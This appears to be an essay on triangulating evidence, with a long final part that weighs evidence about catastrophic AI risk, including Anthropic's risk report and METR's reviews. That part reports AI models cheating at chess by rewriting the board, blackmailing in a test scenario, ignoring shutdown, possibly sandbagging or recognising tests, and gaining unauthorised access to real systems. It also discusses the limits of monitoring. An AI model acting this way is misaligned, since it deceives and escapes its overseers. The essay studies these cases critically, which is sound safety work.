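A model with βₖ near zero gets a large weight, and the weight falls quickly as βₖ moves away from zero. The constant a controls how quickly. In their analyses, Bhattacharya and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the cube root of the number of people, which gives 0.1 for 1,000 people.

For a model that adjusts for confounders, the test uses a variable that precedes and influences the exposure, such as education in a study of blood glucose and heart disease. If the adjustment is sufficient, education should not predict heart disease among people with the same glucose level and the same measured confounders. If it does, the analyst has probably missed a confounder, or education affects heart disease other than through glucose.

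The error in the combined estimate has an upper limit:

|ψ − θ| ≤ (largest error of any model) / (1 + D)

If at least one model is both correct and testable, D is at least e^(ε²/a²)/m, where m is the number of wrong models and ε is the smallest absolute value of βₖ among them. With one correct model, two wrong ones, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the divisor is 1 + e⁴/2, or about 28, which Bhattacharya and colleagues round to 30. The combined error is then at most about 1/28 of the worst model's error.

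This protection depends heavily on how easily the test detects a wrong model. If ε is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the divisor falls from 28 to 2.4. Unlike voting, the method doesn't need most of the models to be correct, but it has no guarantee unless at least one model is both correct and testable. A correct model that can't be tested with the data may get little weight, and a wrong one whose βₖ happens to be near zero may get a lot.

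The main background assumption is faithfulness, which rules out separate causal paths cancelling out and making related variables look unrelated. Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation can be fairly common and makes ε small.

Bhattacharya and colleagues applied the method to data from the Framingham Heart Study, with education as the testing variable. They adjusted only for sex so that the adjustment model would be hard to justify. The table shows the estimated effect of above-average blood glucose on coronary heart disease, in percentage points.

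| Model | Estimated effect | βₖ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for sex | 8.6 (4.8 to 11.5) | −0.04 | 0.45 |
| Effect traced through high blood pressure | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.6) | −0.02 | 0.55 |
| Education as an instrument | −312 (−1,470 to 1,109) | −0.41 | About 0 |
| Combined | 4.4 (2.6 to 6.2) | | |

The method rightly discarded the instrument's estimate, which is impossible because a risk cannot change by more than 100 percentage points. But the first two intervals don't overlap, so at most one of those models is likely to be right. The combined estimate of 4.4 is a compromise between their conflicting answers and lies outside both intervals.

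The tests also seem to have been too lenient. The second model got the most weight, even though it makes the doubtful assumption that glucose affects the heart only by raising blood pressure. The first model did well even though adjusting for sex alone left considerable bias, since adding other confounders, such as age, reduced its estimate from 8.6 to about 5. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that it did well because sex is one of the strongest confounders. All the models also use the same records, so errors in diagnosing heart disease could affect every estimate without any test detecting them.

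### Automated triangulation

Language models can now extract results from far more papers than a team of reviewers could read. In *Evidence triangulator*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used language models to collect 942 studies of salt and blood pressure, and concluded that the evidence strongly supports an effect. Support was weaker for an effect on cardiovascular disease and death, based on 124 studies.

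The system first identifies the exposure and outcome in each paper, then the direction of the result and whether it was statistically significant. Shi and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds, and has a maximum of 1. The system scored 0.96 for significance and 0.86 for direction, so errors about direction were not rare.

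An earlier version, *A Large Language Model Approach to Extracting Causal Evidence across Study Designs*, describes how a language model used titles and abstracts to record each study's design and whether the outcome increased, decreased or did not change. The analysis covered 325 trials, 554 observational studies and only 3 Mendelian randomization studies. Its summary score for convergence was 0.313, which Shi and colleagues described as moderate support. The later version reported strong support with only 60 more studies, so the label probably depends a good deal on the scoring rules.

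None of the extracted items assesses bias. A study's design can suggest possible biases, but it doesn't show whether confounding was severe or which way it pushed the result. Counting only the direction of each effect also ignores its size. If all thirteen observational studies of beta-carotene had found significant protection and the five trials and one genetic study had not, a simple count would favour protection by thirteen to six.

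Newer language models would probably make fewer extraction errors, but judging bias would still require more than an abstract. For now, the system is most useful for finding studies and showing where different designs give conflicting results. People can then examine those conflicts in the full papers.

### When not to give a single number

Reviewers should not combine results that measure different things. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that researchers can convert drinks per day into drinks per week, but not the frequency of binge drinking into average daily consumption. They consider formal methods for quantitative triangulation to be still being developed, and think that finding out why studies differ is often more valuable than calculating one overall effect.

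When reviewers know the direction of each bias but not its size, they can bracket the effect. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, recommends plotting studies in groups with opposing expected biases to do this. If reviewers don't know the direction either, any correction they choose is largely a guess, so they should report the estimates separately. Separate estimates may still be enough for a decision, because policymakers sometimes need to know only whether an exposure is harmful or beneficial.

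Separate estimates are also better when results differ greatly for unknown reasons. For maternal glucose and birthweight, an average would be too high if the cohorts were right and too low if the trial and the genetic study were right. It would also hide a disagreement that better data could help resolve.

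## Sources of bias in the evidence about AI risk

Before trusting a cohort study or a trial, epidemiologists ask what is most likely to distort it and in which direction. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) work mostly with theoretical arguments, surveys of experts, forecasts, laboratory demonstrations, safety tests run by AI developers, and reports of incidents, and rarely have cohorts or trials. The same questions apply to each of these kinds of evidence, though the answers are less certain.

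The claim to test is that advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse of AI, or problems such as false information and lost jobs. Some of the evidence does cover these, so two sources can disagree because they address different questions, as happened with hormone therapy. The claim is also easy to defend if "could" means any chance above zero. Most of the dispute is about how large the chance is, so the biases that matter are those that make the risk look larger or smaller than it is.

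The vitamin E trials eventually showed roughly how wrong the cohort studies had been. Nothing comparable exists for AI risk, so judgements about the direction of a bias must rely on reasoning and indirect checks.

### Theoretical arguments

A theoretical argument draws conclusions from premises about how capable AI systems would behave, without adding new observations. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned systems (ones with unintended or undesirable goals) that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans; (5) this will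 continue until humanity has lost control completely; and (6) that loss will be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the earlier ones, so a reader can multiply six probabilities to get the overall risk. Assigning 90% to every step gives an overall risk of 53%, while 70% gives 12% and 50% gives less than 2%. Few data exist that could show which of these estimates is right.

Much of the argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all want power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it regardless of their other goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but robbing a bank would conflict with others, such as fairness. According to Thorstad, the argument needs the much stronger premise that a wide range of agents would pursue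 power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar objection to the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off.

These are good objections to the argument, but they don't show that its conclusion is false. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that Thorstad's case is mainly negative. Thorstad also had some choice over which premise to attack. Carlsmith's argument requires only that "some" misaligned systems seek power, and a single very capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

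Thorstad's evidence that newer systems understand human values is also weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is one answer to a leading question, and a system that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently when it has a task to finish.

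Other sceptical arguments also have doubtful premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) outlines the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence only through human frailty. On this view, reducing that frailty would reduce the danger and is worth doing for other reasons too, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The paper calls this last step debatable, and it does look weak, because people may not reduce the relevant frailties in time.

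How an argument divides up the future can also affect its estimate of the risk. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. The risk is the probability that all four fail. It is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and about 41% if that chance is 80%.

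Leaving a possible route to survival off this list makes the risk look too high. A fifth route that worked half the time would halve both figures. Carlsmith's list can lead to the opposite error, because a reader who forgets that each step assumes the earlier ones will set the later probabilities too low. Worried and sceptical writers can both choose premises that suit them, and nobody has shown whether the published arguments overestimate or underestimate the risk overall.

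### Expert surveys

Surveys record what researchers say they believe when they spend about 15 minutes answering. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The paper appeared in October 2025, two years after the survey took place in October 2023. The question closest to the claim asked how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%.

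A different random group answered a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind. Its median was 5%, half the median for the narrower question, even though the broader event must be at least as likely. The two groups' answers differed less than the medians suggest. About 47% of people gave at least 10% on the broader question, compared with 51% on the narrower one. People tend to choose round numbers, so this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

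Only 15% of the people invited took part. On another question, which every participant received, 58% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at 5% or more. One can calculate, much as Cornfield did for smoking, how much the people who didn't reply would have to differ from those who did to change the result. If fewer than 49% of them would have answered 5% or more, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. That nine-point gap between the two groups is plausible.

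AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the organisation that ran the survey, gives reasons to doubt that worried researchers produced the median of 5%. The invitation did not mention risk, and the organisers paid people to take part. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, which makes it unlikely that committed worriers explain the result. This is weaker evidence against bias from people who didn't reply because they find such questions silly. A tiny informal poll suggested that people who didn't reply because of their opinions might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely.

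Other differences between people who reply and those who don't could bias the result in either direction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a researcher who ignored an invitation suggests that such surveys attract more junior people and people keen to be heard. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. Researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would make the risk look smaller.

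Selection can have a very large effect when people attend an event because of its topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at an event at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of the broader question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40 to 60% range. The paper lists several possible reasons why this differed from the researchers' 5%, including the audience's self-selection, the changed wording and the two years between the surveys.

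The effect of expertise is also hard to separate from selection. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. The second explanation is reverse causation, and a single survey can't rule it out.

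O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used a very different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In mid-2024, they asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

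The question doesn't support that conclusion, because someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% is a share of people, and the 5% in the other survey is a probability, so the two figures don't conflict. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, their respondents also put false information at the top and powerful AI with the wrong goals much lower. The two surveys agree fairly well when the questions are similar.

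The 4,260 responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. The response rate they report, 7.6%, is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

Asking people only for their biggest worry probably makes the risk from AI look smaller, while asking directly for a percentage may make it look larger. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Nobody has run this test on AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, so the effect on their answers is uncertain.

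### Forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasting studies also record opinions, but they define the event precisely and often include superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the likelihood of an AI-related global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

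These figures cover more than misaligned AI. A terrorist could cause such a catastrophe by using AI to make a virus, even if no system acted against its developers' intentions. Some forecasters said AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. This breadth inflates the figures, by an unknown amount, as estimates of the risk from misaligned AI. The figures also leave out any outcome in which humanity loses control but most people survive, which biases them downward.

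Critics of low forecasts usually say that forecasters are biased towards caution about unprecedented events. Forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, and AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale. The best evidence of such caution comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%.

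Underestimating how well AI will do on a mathematics test does not necessarily mean underestimating how dangerous it will be. The forecasters who underestimated AI progress also expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about every technology. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. On average, superforecasters thought AI less dangerous than the experts did, but the forecasting record so far gives little reason to prefer either group's view.

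Waiting may do little to show which forecasts of AI risk are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The chance of no such catastrophe was therefore 80% according to the worried group and 99.88% according to the sceptics. If none happens by 2100, the odds in favour of the sceptics' forecast would rise by only a quarter, since 99.88 divided by 80 is about 1.25.

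Forecasters' caution about unprecedented events probably makes their forecasts of catastrophe too low, although this plausible guess has little direct support. Asking people to imagine rapid progress and then a disaster could have the opposite effect by making the disaster easier to picture.

### Laboratory demonstrations

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers put a model in an artificial situation and watch what it does. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, review experiments on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. In one, researchers asked models to play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. Models were especially likely to cheat when the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play.

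Summerfield and colleagues think the claim that o3 often cheats is justified. But they object that the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

Their broader criticism is that many of these scenarios are contrived. In one study, a model playing an office assistant found out about an employee's affair and used it for blackmail. According to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that the model can blackmail someone, but it is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

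Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers gave great weight to striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee and found that its trainers had unconsciously prompted its signs.

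Selecting striking results can greatly exaggerate how common a behaviour is. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time in every situation, and researchers try 50 situations ten times each. The chance that it misbehaves two or more times out of ten in at least one situation is 56%. A paper about only that situation would report a rate of at least 20%. Such selection matters less if the question is whether the model ever misbehaves, because one genuine case is enough.

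Many of the studies also lack a good control. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish some maths problems and then tell it to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. This would work like a negative control. If models wavered just as often over desserts, conflicting instructions would explain the result better than a wish to avoid being shut down. That would be reassuring about the model's motives but less so about safety, because a model that ignores a shutdown command out of confusion has still failed to shut down.

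The critics' evidence deserves the same scrutiny. Summerfield and colleagues also chose their examples and don't count how many studies lack controls, though they acknowledge that some of the research avoids these faults. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. But few papers in any field could cite a replication of themselves, because other researchers can seldom replicate a study before it is published. The sample was also very small, and only one person assessed the papers.

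There are good reasons to expect contrived scenarios and selective reporting to inflate the apparent rate of misbehaviour, but nobody has measured by how much. Separately, today's rates could overestimate or underestimate the rates in much more advanced systems.

### Developers' own safety tests

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour, usually before release. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how much harm is likely. A model below a threshold has therefore passed a test of ability, which is only one part of the risk.

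Some safety tests depend on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how reliable this reasoning is. According to Summerfield and colleagues, researchers gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions, for example by hiding the answer in the question's metadata. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning mentioned them in only 20 to 30% of those cases. That doesn't mean the models were hiding anything, because nobody knows how closely such text should match the process that produces an answer.

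A tester who relies on a model's written reasoning could miss a lot, which would make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a model acts on a dangerous goal in 1% of runs. If the tester always notices, there is only a 5% chance of finding nothing in 300 runs. If the tester notices a quarter of the time, the chance is 47%, and it would take about 1,200 runs to bring it back down to 5%. Tests of ability are biased in the same direction, because a tester who gives up too early or doesn't find the right instructions will conclude that a model can't do something when it can.

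Bias from models recognising tests is harder to account for. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will have the same bias. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models distinguished transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. They object that sorting transcripts is not the same as realising "I am being tested now", and that the study didn't show that models change their behaviour as a result. Recognition could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that detects a fictional scenario may play the villain if the story seems to call for one.

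Commercial interest probably biases developers' reports toward lower risk, since a company that finds a serious problem may have to delay a product. If so, a worrying result in a developer's report is stronger evidence than a reassuring one, just as a finding of harm is more convincing in a study biased toward protection. But a company can also benefit from an alarming result, because it makes the product look powerful, so this argument is weaker than it would be for a drug company reporting side effects. Researchers could check the direction of this bias by comparing developers' results with independent tests of the same models.

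Developers' findings can also change in the retelling. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described how the model, pretending to be blind, persuaded a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve an online test designed to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues note that later accounts often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which the model couldn't do.

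A test can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing, which produces measurement error with no predictable direction. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Several interviewees, including some with technical backgrounds, said that common computational tests fail to capture what harm to people means in practice. People already interested in research with human subjects were more likely to agree to an interview, so this view may be less common in the field as a whole.

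### Incident reports

Incident reports describe what AI systems have done outside the laboratory, so they avoid the problem of contrived scenarios. But Murray and colleagues say there are few data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. One of the larger collections they mention comes from a 2025 analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI-powered cyberattacks. The analysts chose representative types of attack, identified the steps that take attackers the most resources, and estimated how much AI reduces the resources needed.

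Those incidents are evidence about people who use AI as a weapon but provide almost no evidence about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Including them in a general count of "AI incidents" would make that second risk look better documented than it is. The same problem will probably affect future records. In the 2026 forecasting survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The most commonly expected causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

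Under-reporting makes the risk look smaller. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about failures, and nobody can report misbehaviour they haven't noticed. If misaligned systems conceal what they do, the most relevant incidents are the most likely to be missing. Publicity makes the risk look larger, because a strange story about a disobedient chatbot can spread widely and appear in a database several times, while thousands of uneventful hours of use go unrecorded. Nobody knows which effect is larger, or whether the balance is changing. A rising count of incidents could therefore reflect more misbehaviour, more users or more attention.

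The absence of a catastrophe so far is also evidence, but not much. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were constant, three years without one would rule out only annual risks above about 63%, with 95% confidence. Even that limit applies only to systems like those in use during those years, while the claim of catastrophic risk is about more advanced ones.

### The biases compared

The table shows whether each bias raises or lowers the apparent risk that AI will cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions.

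| Evidence | Bias | Direction | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Freedom in choosing premises | Unknown | Both sides have this freedom |
| Expert surveys | Who answers | Unknown | Checks make a large upward bias from worried researchers unlikely, but nobody knows the views of those who didn't reply |
| Expert surveys | Asking for a percentage | Possibly up | Seen in college graduates, not tested in AI researchers |
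| Expert surveys | Asking only for the biggest worry | Down | Follows from the question |
| Forecasts | Caution about unprecedented events | Probably down | Weak, based on questions about AI's abilities |
| Forecasts | Few resolved questions | Unknown | Accuracy so far is unrelated to views on long-term risk |
| Laboratory demonstrations | Contrived scenarios and selection of striking results | Up | Good reasons, but size not measured |
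| Developers' tests | Commercial interest | Probably down | Plausible, but not measured |
| Developers' tests | Incomplete effort to draw out abilities | Down | Follows from the method, but size unknown |
| Developers' tests | Models that recognise tests | Unknown | Down if they then behave better, up if they play along |
| Incident reports | Under-reporting | Down | Good reasons, but size unknown |
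| Incident reports | Publicity | Up | Plausible, but the balance with under-reporting is unknown |

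## Whether evidence about AI risk can be triangulated

Triangulation could use the opposing biases in the evidence about AI risk, but only if that evidence addresses one question and its sources of error are separate. A claim by Anthropic is specific enough to test this. In August 2026, the company stated that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the claim and agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

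The comparison below is a reconstruction, not a published analysis. Anthropic did not present its case as a triangulation, and Lawlor and colleagues wrote their five criteria for epidemiology, though they thought much of their paper might be relevant to other fields.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model used only inside the company. It makes eight claims, most of them about what the models can do, what they are inclined to do, and what would stop them.

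On ability, Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing). On inclination, it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It also thinks severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undiscovered is very unlikely. On safeguards, it thinks monitoring and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) would probably prevent a catastrophe, though it is less sure of this if the misalignment is pervasive and undiscovered.

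The claim about undiscovered misalignment comes closest to triangulation, because Anthropic supports it with four separate arguments. The table lists an obvious way each argument could mislead.

| Argument | Anthropic's conclusion about pervasive, undiscovered misalignment | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely | Earlier models may have had the same hidden problem, or newer ones may differ |
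| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely | The designed training may not resemble the real training |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely | Nobody fully knows which features of training cause misalignment |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely | Models may recognise the tests and behave better |

Anthropic's overall conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than that of any of the four arguments. That is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. But a model that concealed its goals well could pass the tests, and if earlier models had done the same, experience with them would be falsely reassuring too. Such a shared bias limits how much the arguments can show together. If a misaligned model has a one-in-five chance of looking fine on all four counts, the four arguments together can reduce the odds of misalignment by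 at most a factor of five.

Anthropic also chose, produced and interpreted most of this evidence. Its report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which might catch errors of reasoning but is not independent evidence about whether Claude models hide their goals.

### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld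 from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The big advantage of an argument from limited capabilities is that it holds whatever the model's goals are. If a model can't seize control of a company's computers without being caught, it doesn't much matter whether its good behaviour in tests is sincere. The argument still depends partly on the model's motives, because a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on tests of ability (known as sandbagging), though abilities also show up outside tests.

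An earlier review shows how this can help. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested the model was incapable of automating research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. These two pieces of evidence have fairly different weaknesses. To hide the ability, the model would have had to sandbag both in METR's tests and for its many users. There was no such public record for Model 2, because only Anthropic had used it.

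Two reviewers can agree that a risk is low but disagree about why. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, times the chance that it is misaligned, times the chance that safeguards fail. One reviewer might put these at 20%, 1% and 50%, and another at 1%, 20% and 50%. Both get a risk of 0.1%. If both then put the first chance at 50% for a new model, the first reviewer's estimate of the risk rises to 0.25% and the second's to 5%. (These numbers are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR has endorsed them.) METR's agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence of what it would conclude about much more capable ones.

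The argument from limited capabilities may not last long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, and that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to measure the limits of their abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the July models, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

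### The five criteria applied

Anthropic's case partly meets the requirement that approaches have unrelated biases. Evidence about ability and evidence about motives can be wrong independently of each other, except where sandbagging affects both. The four arguments about undiscovered misalignment are less independent. METR's October review does not add another approach, because the reviewers used Anthropic's own report, much as a referee comments on an existing study.

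Triangulation requires all approaches to address the same question, and the evidence about AI risk mostly doesn't. Ability, motive and safeguards are separate parts of the risk. Evidence that a model can't do something and evidence that it isn't inclined to do it don't estimate the same quantity, so neither can reveal an error in the other. Evidence from elsewhere also addresses different questions. The survey of AI authors covered advanced AI in general, and the forecasters considered the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100, while Anthropic's claim is about particular models on a particular date, so all three could be right. "Low" is also vague, since a reader could take it to mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

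Triangulation is more promising within a single link, such as whether Model 2 has hidden goals. Researchers could investigate that one question by observing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data. Good behaviour during tests might mislead researchers who relied on the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't change the training data.

The nearest equivalent to the criterion about the timing of exposure is which models the evidence covers, when, and in what use. Anthropic meets this quite well because it gives a date and names the models. But some of its evidence comes from earlier models, and it lists sudden changes with scale as one of its limitations.

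Anthropic also largely meets the requirement to state the main sources of bias. It acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Such openness is common in the field. In the pilot study of ten alignment papers that found no independent verification, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations, though the criterion for this was lenient.

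The last criterion is that researchers state the direction of each bias and ideally combine approaches whose biases oppose each other. Nearly all the limitations Anthropic lists would lead it to underestimate the risk. If every line of evidence underestimates the risk, the combined evidence can provide a lower bound, but reassurance requires an upper bound.

Evidence with the opposite bias could help. Contrived experiments probably exaggerate misbehaviour, so it would be reassuring if researchers put a model under heavy pressure, gave it many chances to do harm, and it did none. Good behaviour in an ordinary test would be less reassuring. Even the result under pressure would be much less reassuring if the model recognised that it was being tested.

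### No catastrophes to calibrate against

Aviation engineers can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have records of failures and a good idea of how aircraft fail. Navaie points out that alignment researchers lack the base rates, well-defined kinds of failure and stable conditions that would make such a target meaningful. Smaller incidents can provide some data, but it's hard to know what to divide them by to get a failure rate.

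Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

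Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have accessed the internet. Staff later came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in about 120 million, roughly 2,600 times lower. The lower rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm, because most of the extra transcripts probably offered no such chance. Calculating the risk of cervical cancer across the whole population, men included, would be the same mistake. The higher rate is not a general one either, since every incident came from a single partner's tests,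 and none was a catastrophe.

### Subjects that may respond to the test

People sometimes behave differently in a trial, although a tumour grows the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. An AI model might likewise behave well because it recognises a test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a related problem with training, which is that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

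Navaie goes further and suggests that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only if deceptive models pass more often than well-aligned ones. Suppose well-aligned models pass 95% of the time, deceptive ones 99%, and openly misaligned ones 30%. A pass then makes open misalignment much less likely, but it hardly changes the odds between a deceptive model and a well-aligned one (0.99/0.95 is 1.04). A test that barely distinguishes these two is a more modest problem than the one Navaie describes.

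The cybersecurity incidents also show that being in a test does not always make a model look safer. Claude may have attacked systems that it would have left alone if it had known they were real, or it may have ignored signs that they were real. Companies have an interest in which explanation people accept. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

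### The same groups and the same few models

A handful of companies make the most capable models, so most evidence about those models comes from the same few sources. The four participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risk, were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A mistaken assumption shared by these companies could affect nearly all the evidence.

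Evaluators may not be very separate from the companies either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, but a veto still matters because readers never learn what a blocked review contained.

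These ties are a good reason to discount METR's agreement somewhat, but a much weaker reason to discount its repeated published criticisms of Anthropic's evidence, which go against the bias that Gyges suspects. Someone who distrusts METR's independence should take those criticisms more seriously than its overall conclusion.

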